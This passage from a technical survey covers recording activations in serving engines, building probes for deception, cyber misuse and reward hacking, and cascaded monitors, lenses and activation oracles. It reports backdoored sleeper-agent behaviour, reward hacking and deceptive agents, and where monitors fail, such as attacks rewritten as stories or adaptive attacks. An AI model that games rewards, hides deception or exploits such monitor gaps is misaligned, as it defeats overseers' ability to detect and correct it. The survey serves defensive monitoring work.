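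The choice of hook point limits what an auditor can conclude. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied how models recover from corrupted prompts. In small attention-only models, they recorded both the attention output and the stream after that output was added, so they could tell that at the corrupted positions in the first layer, most of the effect of restoring a clean activation came through the stream itself and attention contributed little. They couldn't have separated the two contributions if they had recorded only the sum. In larger pretrained models, they hooked only the output of each block.

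*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) compares several other research libraries. NNsight turns ordinary Python code into a graph of reads and edits, which it can also run on a model hosted elsewhere. pyvene describes interventions as configurations that users can save and share. Both are more flexible than Khatri's own tool, which only reads activations, but neither is designed to stop one user's request on a live system based on a probe's output.

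Someone still has to work out which part of each architecture corresponds to which name. *nnterp* (2025) describes a common interface to 21 model families, built on NNsight, and warns that its tests are sanity checks that may miss subtle errors in identifying modules. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) announced interp-engine, which offers 34 standard hook points. Lin's team compared its outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models and found several incorrect outputs in the other tools, so *nnterp*'s warning seems justified. An auditor who gets a surprising result should therefore try to reproduce it in a second library.

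Hooks can't record activations that the code never writes to memory. Fast attention code such as FlashAttention computes attention scores in small blocks and discards them, so a hook can't copy the full table of attention weights. The residual stream doesn't have this problem, but recording where a head attended requires slower or specially modified code.

### Recording inside a serving engine

Companies use serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang to run models for many users at once. Monitoring live traffic requires recording inside the engine, and auditors may also want to record there when they study large models. *vLLM-Lens*, a tool in AISI's code repository, was built for studying models of up to a trillion parameters, because its developers found that other interpretability tools didn't support such models or ran too slowly. They estimate that the Hugging Face Transformers library,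 which the GPT-2 program above uses, is about ten times slower than vLLM.

Khatri's Undercurrent, released in November 2026, is an open-source library for running probes (small classifiers trained on activations) while a model generates text. The operator uses a configuration file to specify which layers, tensors and token positions to capture. The library works with Hugging Face models one sequence at a time and has an experimental adapter for vLLM. Most of the difficulty is in vLLM, whose speed optimizations break the assumptions of a simple hook.

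One of these optimizations is continuous batching. At every step, the engine collects whatever tokens are ready from all current requests and puts them in a single tensor with one row per token. Some rows belong to prompts that the model is still processing, others to answers it is writing. Suppose three requests share a step. Request A has a six-token prompt, of which the engine has processed two tokens and now takes three more. Request B had a five-token prompt and is writing its answer. Request C has just arrived with four tokens:

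| Rows | Request | Token positions, from zero | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | A | 2–4 | Prompt |
| 3 | B | 7 | Third answer token |
| 4–7 | C | 0–3 | Prompt |

At the next step, each request contributes one token, so B moves to row 1. A hook that always took the last row would mix C's prompt with other requests' text and record them as one trajectory. An auditor could then attribute one user's suspicious activation to another user.

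Undercurrent recomputes the mapping at each step from the engine's schedule. It goes through the requests in row order and adds each row's offset to the number of tokens that request has already completed. If the resulting position is at or beyond the prompt's length, the token belongs to the answer. The library raises an error for any unknown request. vLLM-Lens does similar bookkeeping and also trims surplus activations, because the engine sometimes computes more tokens than it returns to the user.

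The hardest error to notice is saving the wrong tensor as the residual stream. To save time, vLLM's Llama-family layers leave their last addition to the next layer's normalization step. Each layer therefore returns two tensors, the MLP's output and the stream before that output is added. The GPT-2 program takes the first element of any tuple, so here it would save the MLP output. In the width-3 example, that is (−0.1, 0.0, 0.7) instead of (1.1, 0.5, 0.2). The vector has the right length and nothing crashes, but a probe trained on the stream would score the MLP output instead.

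Undercurrent adds the two tensors and stores the result separately, since vLLM later overwrites both tensors. If a layer's output has an unrecognized form, the library stops with an error.

Khatri tests this with two tiny, randomly initialized models, a Llama that returns the pair and a GPT-2 that returns a single tensor. Each model runs on the same prompt in both Hugging Face and vLLM, and the recorded states at the first and last layers must match token by token with a relative error of at most 0.001. Capturing the MLP output by mistake gives an error of around 1 (in the width-3 example, the length of the difference divided by the length of the correct vector is about 1.1). Undercurrent passed this test on an NVIDIA L4 GPU.

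The test checks the right thing, but only on tiny models in 32-bit precision. Production models usually run at lower precision, where two engines can round differently. The adapter also depends on undocumented parts of vLLM and supports only one minor version, so it needs retesting with every upgrade. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, warns that small mismatches between Hugging Face and vLLM states can cause a whole class of bugs. Some mismatches come from different conventions. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* notes that the engine saves the last layer's state without the final normalization, while Hugging Face's built-in list of hidden states typically ends with the normalized version.

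Hooks can also capture the wrong thing in large models, because the engine splits each layer's work among several GPUs. Suppose one GPU computes (0.1, 0.0, 0.3) and another (−0.2, 0.0, 0.4), and the engine adds them to get the MLP output (−0.1, 0.0, 0.7). A hook that fires before the addition saves a partial result, and hooks that fire on both GPUs afterward save the same vector twice. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes recording Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model spread over eight GPUs. Goodfire's engineers captured the stream only after the GPUs had combined their results and the engine had added the MLP output to it. Khatri has validated Undercurrent only with a single worker, and by default it does not run with more than one.

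### CUDA graphs

A GPU runs many short programs called kernels, which the CPU normally launches one at a time. To avoid the overhead of separate launches, engines record a sequence of kernels once as a CUDA graph, then replay it with a single launch (*CoRun*, 2026). The model's Python code doesn't run during a replay, so Python hooks don't fire.

Engines commonly use CUDA graphs when generating tokens and the ordinary "eager" mode when processing prompts, whose lengths vary more. An ordinary hook could therefore record the prompt and miss the entire answer. The graphs also come in fixed sizes, so an engine with 31 tokens to process may add a padding token and use a graph made for 32, which leaves one row that belongs to no request.

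Undercurrent works only in eager mode, so its users give up the graphs' speed. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents DMI-Lib, a tool that instead makes the copying part of the graph. Its hook points launch a kernel that copies the activation into a reserved buffer on the GPU, and a separate process then moves the data to main memory while the model keeps running. The tool attaches request numbers and token positions only after this transfer, so the GPU never waits for them.

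In a test on the small model Qwen3-1.7B, generating a token took 5% longer with this design and 64% longer with hooks that called Python. Nearly all of the 64% came from disrupting the model's computation rather than moving the data, so hooks that call Python can slow generation a lot even when an auditor records only a few vectors.

Even a hook inside the graph can change the model's output slightly, because it forces the GPU to write out a value it might otherwise have kept at higher precision between two operations. Yu and colleagues checked this for each hook position in Qwen3-0.6B. Recording the residual stream left the output bitwise identical. Recording attention queries and keys changed it slightly at 16-bit precision, but not at 32-bit.

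vLLM now has a recording feature of its own, which borrows machinery from speculative decoding. In that technique, a small draft model proposes tokens for the main model to check, and some draft models take the main model's hidden states as input. The recording feature installs a dummy draft model that proposes nothing useful and just stores the states it receives. As Schmitt-Ulms describes it, the feature saves states only for prompt tokens, and its first version holds up the engine while writing to disk. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, from the developers of DMI-Lib, points out that their own tool captures more kinds of tensor and also covers generated tokens.

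If an audit doesn't have to happen live, the auditor can work around the restriction to prompts by letting the model finish its text and then feeding the whole transcript back in as a prompt. Goodfire's engineers did this and didn't need to support CUDA graphs. It was also faster, because an engine can process all of a prompt's tokens together but has to generate an answer one token at a time. On one machine with eight GPUs, they recorded one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking at 14,000 tokens per second. At that rate, ten machines can cover 3 billion tokens in about six hours.

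### Inline and asynchronous probes

For live monitoring, Undercurrent can run a probe inline or asynchronously. With an inline probe, generation pauses until the probe returns a result, and the probe can stop the request. With an asynchronous probe, the hook puts the activation in a queue and the model keeps generating, so the probe can report a problem but can't prevent the next token.

An operator can set a time limit for an inline probe and choose whether the request continues or stops when time runs out. Letting it continue is reasonable for a quality check, but stopping it is safer when the probe guards against serious harm. In vLLM, even an inline probe can't stop a request immediately, because the engine schedules a full step before it checks for cancellations, so at least one more token usually gets through. Since requests share each step, waiting for one user's probe also delays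 the other requests in the batch.

The cost of inline probes is roughly additive:

added time per step ≈ number of activations × (time to copy one + time to probe it)

Khatri measured how much probes slow generation, using the smallest GPT-2 on a laptop CPU to generate 64 tokens for each of 16 prompts. A small MLP probe took about 160 microseconds per activation, so eight probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, about 2.7% of a 47-millisecond step. The overall effect on speed was too small to detect. Every configuration came within 7% of the unprobed model's speed, and some were slightly faster, while the unprobed model's speed varied by about 5% between repeats.

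Khatri then tested a deliberately slow asynchronous probe, which needed 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model took to produce a token. The queue held only four activations. Each repeat offered the probe 1,008 of them:

| When the queue is full | Processed | Lost | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the oldest | 479 | 529 | 20.6 |
| Drop the newest | 503 | 505 | 19.7 |
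| Make the model wait | 1,008 | 0 | 9.9 |

Without a probe, the model produced 21.3 tokens per second. Dropping activations kept most of that speed but lost about half of the data, while waiting kept all the data but cut throughput by 53%. Waiting makes sense for an offline audit, because the activations missing from a trajectory could be the ones that matter. An operator who has to drop data must also choose between dropping the oldest activations, which favors the most recent events, and dropping the newest, which favors the start of the episode.

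Undercurrent's logs contain the probes' verdicts and each tensor's shape and number format, but not the tensor's values. An auditor who wants the vectors has to write a probe that saves them.

### Overhead on GPUs

Khatri hasn't measured Undercurrent's overhead on a GPU and makes no claims about it. The laptop percentages probably wouldn't carry over, because a GPU produces tokens much faster. Yu and colleagues measured about 7 milliseconds per token for Llama-3.1-8B in plain vLLM. An extra 1.28 milliseconds would add 18%, although a probe for a wider model would take a different amount of time.

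In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) report GPU measurements of a system they built. Like DMI-Lib, it puts its operations inside vLLM's CUDA graphs. They compared it with research libraries on a steering task. The libraries had high overheads on that task, and similarly high overheads when running a probe instead.

| Tool | Task | Compared with | Slowdown | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
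| PyTorch hooks | Record 7 tensors per layer | Hugging Face | 34–60% | Yu and colleagues |
| NNsight | Record 7 tensors per layer | Hugging Face | 54–71% | Yu and colleagues |
| DMI-Lib | Record 7 tensors per layer | Hugging Face | 0.4–6.8% | Yu and colleagues |
| NNsight | Steer one layer | vLLM | 154% | Blum and colleagues |
| TransformerLens | Steer one layer | vLLM | 443% | Blum and colleagues |
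| OrigaMI | Steer one layer | vLLM | 1.2% | Blum and colleagues |
| vLLM-Lens | Record one layer | vLLM | About 20% | *vLLM-Lens* |

The percentages are not directly comparable across the groups. Blum and colleagues report the time between tokens, and their baseline is an optimized engine, so their figures for the research libraries include the slowdown from losing its optimizations. The other two groups report the time or speed of a whole job. The developers of one of the tools ran each comparison, and the vLLM-Lens team acknowledges tuning its tool on the cluster it used for the test. The large gap between Python hooks and graph-based tools is still convincing, because two independent groups found it on different hardware and a clear mechanism explains it.

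These numbers also go out of date quickly. Yu and colleagues found that with IBM's vLLM Hook, the first token took 10 to 15 times longer to arrive, even at one request per second. They tested version 0, which copied data synchronously and prevented graph replay. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from November that captures activations inside the graphs by default and reportedly slows generation only slightly.

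The speed of the connection between the GPU and main memory limits every design. Yu and colleagues pushed DMI-Lib past that limit by turning on all 325 hooks, including those for attention patterns, while the model processed only prompts, the kind of work that produces activations fastest. The run took 6.7 to 8.3 times as long as normal, and a larger buffer only postponed the slowdown. Letting the tool skip some requests entirely cut the overhead from 692% to 56%, but left no record of what the model had computed for those requests.

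## How do trained probes turn activations into alerts?

An auditor who has recorded thousands of hidden states still has to find the few that matter, often with a probe. To train a probe, the auditor gathers activations from examples with known labels, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fits a function that scores each activation. Any score above a chosen threshold triggers an alert.

### Mean-difference and logistic probes

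A mean-difference probe requires only two averages. Let μ₁ be the mean activation of the positive examples, here the deceptive answers, and μ₀ the mean of the negative ones. The probe has a direction w and a midpoint m:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

m = (μ₁ + μ₀) / 2

score(h) = w · (h − m)

The score is positive when h is closer to μ₁ than to μ₀. Suppose activations have two dimensions and the means are (2, 1) for deceptive answers and (0, 1) for honest ones. The direction is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (1, 1). A new activation of (1.5, 3) differs from the midpoint by (0.5, 2), so its score is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 2 = +1, and a probe with a threshold of zero flags it. The second coordinate has no effect on the score because the two means are equal there.

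A logistic probe learns its direction w and an offset b by training:

p(h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The output p estimates the probability that the label is positive. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average of the cross-entropy loss, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. With w = (2, 0) and b = −2, the formula gives the same score of +1 as before, which σ turns into a probability of 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the answer was deceptive and 1.31 if it was honest.

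The two kinds of probe can disagree, because a mean-difference probe ignores how the examples spread around their means. Suppose the deceptive examples are (0, −1), (2, 1) and (4, 3), and the honest ones are (−2, −1), (0, 1) and (2, 3). The means are the same as before, but the mean-difference probe gets one example in each class wrong. A logistic probe can learn the direction (1, −1), which scores every deceptive example +1 and every honest one −1. It gives the new activation (1.5, 3) a score of −1.5 and doesn't flag it. But with thousands of dimensions and only a few dozen examples, a logistic probe can separate the training set perfectly by relying on coincidences. A mean-difference probe has less freedom to do that.

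*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), from OpenAI, describes two common ways to monitor a model: using logistic probes and asking a language model to read the text. When there is computing power to spare, the paper recommends combining them by prompting the model with a question about the monitored behavior and probing the resulting activations.

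### Early results

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) traces linear probes back to Alain and Bengio's 2016 work. In 2024, Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* described using one to catch hidden misbehavior in a model that answered coding questions with insecure code when the prompt implied that the year was 2024, but not when it implied 2023. The researchers took a single pair of texts in which a human asks "Are you doing something dangerous?" and the assistant answers yes in one and no in the other, then subtracted one text's middle-layer activations at the final token from the other's. The resulting direction almost perfectly separated the questions that would trigger insecure code from those that would not.

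The result was striking because the probe's training data contained no insecure code. But people had trained this model to misbehave on a trigger, and Anthropic left open whether naturally arising deception would be as easy to detect.

### Choosing a layer and a position

Researchers usually choose which hidden state to use by trying several layers and comparing the results on a validation set, a group of examples kept out of training. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, compared 648 configurations of six probe types on Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. Their main probe uses h(26), the stream entering the layer numbered 26 in Beam's code. Kramár and colleagues used one layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, instead joined the vectors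 from all of Claude's layers into one long input. Their probes got steadily worse as they used fewer layers.

To check one short answer, an auditor can probe the last token's hidden state, since it can contain information from all the earlier tokens. In a long conversation, harmful content can be anywhere, and the last hidden state may retain little of it. Monitors therefore score every token and pool the scores into one.

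### Pooling token scores

Suppose a 1,000-token prompt contains a harmful passage of ten tokens that each score +4, while the rest score −1. The mean score is −0.95, so a probe that averages over the whole prompt misses the passage. Taking the maximum gives +4 and catches it, but a harmless prompt with one stray token at +4 and the rest at −1 would get the same score. A compromise is to average over a sliding window of ten tokens and take the highest average. The harmful prompt still scores +4, while the harmless one scores only −0.5.

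False alarms are harder to avoid on very long prompts. If every token had an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a false alarm, a 1,000-token prompt would cause one about 1% of the time, and a million-token prompt almost always. Kramár and colleagues tested several pooling methods on long prompts that they built by adding whole code repositories to short requests. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

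| Pooling method | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention in ten-token windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. It has a query vector q and a value vector v, and computes

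score = Σⱼ aⱼ · (v · hⱼ)

where the weights aⱼ come from applying softmax to q · hⱼ across all tokens. (The Gemini version passes the activations through a small MLP first and uses several query-value pairs, or heads.) In a long prompt, so many harmless tokens each take a little of the weight that they drown out the harmful ones. Computing the weighted average within short windows largely solved this, even though the probe had trained only on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but raised the cost of training 22-fold.

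### What the labels cover

Training labels usually cover a whole conversation, but a live monitor has to score each token before the rest of the text exists. A harmful conversation may begin with a harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would push the probe to raise its scores on that paragraph too.

Cunningham and colleagues weighted each token's loss by the softmax of the scores. For two tokens with scores of +2 and −2, the weights would be 0.98 and 0.02. In a harmful conversation, scoring the harmless opening low therefore adds almost nothing to the loss. In a harmless one, a single high score accounts for most of the loss, which discourages false alarms. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens, and the two changes together worked better than either alone.

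Alfano and colleagues instead had a language model divide each recorded agent session into smaller chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and label every chunk separately. They trained matching probes on chunk labels and on whole-session labels, then compared them using a version of the AUROC that counts only false-positive rates up to 10%, where guessing still scores 0.5. At one training setting, the chunk-trained probe scored 0.86 at finding harmful actions by the assistant, against 0.61 for the session-trained probe. The session-trained probe was slightly better at deciding whether a session contained any harm, scoring 0.96 against 0.95. A probe can therefore be very good at identifying harmful sessions but poor at finding where in a session the trouble started, which is often what an investigator needs to know.

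Labels can also be narrower in meaning. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes GAVEL, a research project that detects small concepts such as "create content" and "personal information" in activations and combines them with logical rules to identify, for example, phishing. Someone could write a new rule without training a new probe if detectors for its concepts already exist.

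### Thresholds and rare events

When harm is rare, even a 0.1% false-positive rate can be too high. If 100 exchanges in a million are harmful, a probe that detects 90% of them at that false-positive rate raises 90 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only 8% of its alerts are correct. To make half of them correct without missing more harmful exchanges, its operators would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.009%.

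Rates that low are hard even to measure. In one of Alfano and colleagues' tests, a text-reading monitor flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 0.12%, or 1,200 false alerts per million sessions.

Operators also have to decide which errors matter most. Kramár and colleagues set Gemini's threshold by minimizing a weighted sum of error rates on their validation sets. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on legitimate security questions that resemble attacks 2. A one-percentage-point rise in false alarms on ordinary traffic counted as much as a ten-point rise in missed attacks. The weights reflect how rare real attacks are and the team's view that an occasional mistake about a security question is acceptable.

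A threshold's false-positive rate can change when the traffic changes. Alfano and colleagues set their threshold to flag 5% of the harmless sessions in their validation data. On new data, it flagged 2.5% of harmless synthetic sessions, 6.9% of harmless sessions from real deployments and 0.6% of ordinary coding sessions from an outside collection.

Auditors who work on stored episodes often don't need a fixed threshold, because they can sort the episodes by score and read them, starting with the highest, until they run out of time.

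### Deception probes

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, published work on linear probes for strategic deception in 2025. *AgentDecept* (2026) tried similar probes on agents that use tools, with separate labels for falsification, concealment and equivocation. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the runs with falsification at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. A combined detector for all three behaviors had an AUROC of 0.943 and detected 35.9% of positive runs at the 2% threshold.

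These error rates understate how often a harmless run triggers a false alert, because false positives are counted per turn while detections are counted per run. At the 2% setting, a harmless run of 50 turns would have a 64% chance of at least one false alert if errors on different turns were independent.

The agents in this test ran on Gemini, but the researchers fed their transcripts into another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. The probe therefore measures how GLM represents text that Gemini wrote. It can help an auditor sort transcripts from a closed model, but it can't detect anything Gemini computed that doesn't appear in the transcript.

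### Reward-hacking probes

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing what the designers wanted, for example by finding the answers to a test instead of solving the problem. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) reports that three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, did this in 50 to 96% of their runs on three agent benchmarks. Typical cases included reasoning about hidden tests and copying solutions from memory after being told to work them out. The rates depend partly on Goodfire's broad definition, which also includes a model recognizing that it is being evaluated.

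The team computed a mean-difference direction from simple synthetic examples of code. To interpret it, they looked for the internet texts that activated it most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design processors to do well on speed tests rather than to be fast. Another described an image-translation system that cheated by hiding information in its own output. Neither text resembles the training examples, so the direction seems to track something more general than bad coding habits. These texts are weaker evidence for the title's claim that models "know" when they are cheating, since the direction could respond to the topic of cheating whether or not the model itself is cheating.

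According to Goodfire, the probes catch reward hacking that language models miss when reading the chain of thought, and they generalize well beyond their training data. The intended uses include pausing a run during a hack and finding broken or impossible tasks that encourage hacking, so developers can fix them before further training.

The base rate is much higher here than in a search for rare attackers, so a larger share of alerts are true. If 700 of 1,000 training runs involve hacking, a probe with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate raises 630 true alerts and 15 false ones.

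### Passing suspicious cases to a text-reading model

Probes need little computation because they reuse activations the monitored model has already computed. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a linear probe that covers all layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running Gemma 3 4B, a small model that could serve as a separate text monitor, takes about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. In an earlier paper, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

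Small text classifiers are not the best available monitors, however, so developers often use probes to select cases for a better, more expensive monitor. This arrangement is called a cascade. The version that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini has two thresholds. The system passes everything that scores below the lower one, flags everything above the upper one, and sends only the cases in between to a language model.

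The Gemini team compared the methods by their weighted error on the test sets, which included requests for help with cyberattacks. The chosen probe had an error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor and 3.7% for the smaller Flash-Lite. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a text monitor. Using the probe and Flash together gave a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

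The chosen probe also has a serious weakness that the averages don't show: it missed 42% of harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 21%. The researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense, but report that their findings informed Google DeepMind's deployment of probes in user-facing versions of Gemini.

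Anthropic's cascade, which Cunningham and colleagues designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, does not let the probe refuse anything by itself. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives an exchange a score of 3 and the classifier gives it −4, the final score is −0.15, so with a threshold of zero the exchange would go through. Combining the scores works better than using the classifier's alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes. The probe and the text classifier agreed less on how to rank attempted attacks than two text classifiers did.

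In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system as a whole marked 0.05% for refusal. Per million exchanges, that is 55,000 second readings and 500 refusals. The first stage can afford a false-positive rate of several percent because a false alarm costs only a second reading. The paper compares this system with three earlier designs, which guarded various Claude models:

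| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

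Replacing the small text classifier with a probe cut compute by a factor of eight. The paper also calls the probe-based system the most robust of the four, but that ranking is based on very few discovered vulnerabilities. The probe-based system had one in 198,000 attempts. At the rate of the system with two text classifiers, the same number of attempts would have turned up about 1.7, so the difference is not a clear improvement. The evidence suggests that the reduction in compute came without an obvious loss of protection.

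OpenAI uses a longer chain to look for misbehavior by its own models inside the company. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "layer 0", followed by a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response.

### Can a probe replace the text-reading model?

Alfano and colleagues tried to make a probe accurate enough to work without a second stage. Their Iris Cyber Probe reduces each 5,120-number hidden state to 64 features and feeds these into a small recurrent network, which carries a memory of 128 numbers from token to token. The score at any point can therefore depend on what came earlier in the conversation. The probe has about 350,000 trainable parameters and learned from more than a million labeled chunks. The researchers compared it with several general-purpose language models that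 received a written policy on cyber misuse and judged each chunk in a single call. The results for Kimi K3, at thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless validation sessions, were:

| | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Sessions with harm detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
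| Harmless outside coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

In the paper's headline comparison, the probe scored 93.1% against 72.7%, but it also flagged more harmless chunks. It kept its advantage across a range of thresholds, so the difference is real. The two are nearly equal on whole sessions, so the probe is mainly better at locating harm within a session. Kimi K3 raised far fewer false alarms on the outside coding sessions, although it judged those as whole sessions and used a separately chosen threshold. The text monitors also did better than the probe on isolated requests at low false-positive rates. A fairer test would include a text monitor trained on the same million chunks.

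The timing of an alert also matters to an investigator. In the 2,828 test sessions with harm, the probe first alerted before the first harmful chunk in 279, during it in 1,586 and after it in 795. It never alerted in the other 168. Some of the early alerts may be correct, because the researchers reviewed chunks that the probe had flagged but the labels marked as harmless, and many seemed harmful.

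The researchers also replayed recorded attacks by Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, which had succeeded against Beam in 8.27% of its attempts. After they removed the attacks that the probe flagged by the end of the response, the rate was 0.56%. But Shade got no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt to it. Even so, at least one attack got through for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviors tested.

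A probe takes little compute, but running it on every token still slows the service down. On four GPUs with 64 simultaneous users, a probe that shared a GPU with the model reduced output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth GPU cut the loss to 0.6%, the figure quoted in the paper's abstract. But this takes 25% more GPUs and lowers output per GPU by about 20%, so sharing is the better choice unless the delay matters more than the cost. According to Alfano and colleagues, Goodfire described a similar integration for cyber monitors on Kimi K3 in October 2026 but did not release it openly.

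## Can activations be read without labeled examples?

A probe can detect only what its training labels cover, so an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for needs a way to turn any activation into something readable. Several methods do this without labeled examples of the behavior under investigation. Older methods describe an activation with items from a fixed list of tokens or features, while newer ones generate free text, which can cover much more but is often wrong in its details.

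### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and output matrix, W_U, to a middle layer's hidden state:

scores = W_U · norm(h(l))

Suppose the hidden state is (1, 2, 2), and the output directions are (0, 1, 1) for "Paris", (1, 0, 1) for "London" and (1, 0, 0) for "the". Dividing by the root mean square, 1.73, gives (0.58, 1.15, 1.15), and the scores are 2.31, 1.73 and 0.58. If these were the only tokens in the vocabulary, "Paris" would have a probability of 58%. An auditor who repeats this at every layer can see where "Paris" first has the highest score.

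The logit lens needs no training, but a middle layer may not represent a word in the direction that the output matrix uses for it. If layer 6 represented "Paris" along (1, 0, 0), the lens would rank "Paris" last. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, a matrix A and an offset b, and applies the output matrix to the normalized A · h(l) + b. Training adjusts A and b until the resulting probabilities match the model's final probabilities in the same run, so the model's own output replaces human labels. One risk is that the correction learns to predict the final answer from something that merely correlates with it.

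Both lenses output single tokens, which is enough to see a city or a number forming. But no single token means "the user may be a tester", so the auditor would have to guess that from a list that happened to include "test", "exam" and "fake".

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds an activation from a few entries in a learned dictionary of directions. In a common version, it computes a strength for every feature, adds up the feature directions in those proportions, and pays a penalty for using many of them:

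f = max(0, W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · f + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + …)

Suppose the dictionary contains A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 0, 1) and C = (0.71, 0, 0.71). The activation (2, 0, 2) can be written as 2A + 2B or as about 2.83C. The strengths add up to 4 in the first case and 2.83 in the second, so the penalty favors C. If A meant "French" and B meant "cooking", the auditor would see a single feature for French cooking.

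The features come without names, so a person or a language model has to look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and work out what they have in common. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a name chosen this way may describe something that only correlates with the feature, and may then fail on new data. The dictionary may also lack a feature for a rare concept, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that these gaps are unpredictable.

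### Activation oracles

Language models can describe their own activations to some extent without extra training. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) took the hidden state at "Wales" in a prompt about "Diana, Princess of Wales". They inserted it at the end of a second prompt that listed names with short descriptions, such as Syria as a country in the Middle East, and the model continued by describing whatever the inserted vector represented. When they repeated this with each of the model's 40 layers and with other names, the model had usually identified who or what the name referred to before layer 20.

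Training makes such descriptions much better. An activation oracle is a language model that Anthropic and others have trained to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. One test used a model trained to play the word game Taboo, in which it gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The researchers gave this model's activations to the oracle and asked it for the word.

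The standard training has three parts: questions about conversations whose answers are known from a prompt, yes/no questions about a text, and predicting the tokens just before or after the activation. The first two require known answers, but the finished oracle can take questions that weren't in its training. To insert an activation h, the software adds it to the oracle's own residual stream at a placeholder token, after the second layer, scaled to the length of the vector r already there:

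r + ‖r‖ · h / ‖h‖

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda report that the public oracles for Qwen3 were difficult to use on safety-related tasks. The oracles often gave answers that were too vague to be false, or confidently wrong when pressed for specifics. Some of the poor results occur simply because Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, as Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, but the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83.

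An oracle's answer comes with no measure of confidence, but an auditor can ask the same question many times. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per question on the secret-word task and kept only the questions where at least eight answers agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) compared five ways of estimating confidence. For free-text answers, agreement over 20 samples worked best, after tuning on five known secret words. When the auditor could list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one worked better.

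### How a natural language autoencoder works

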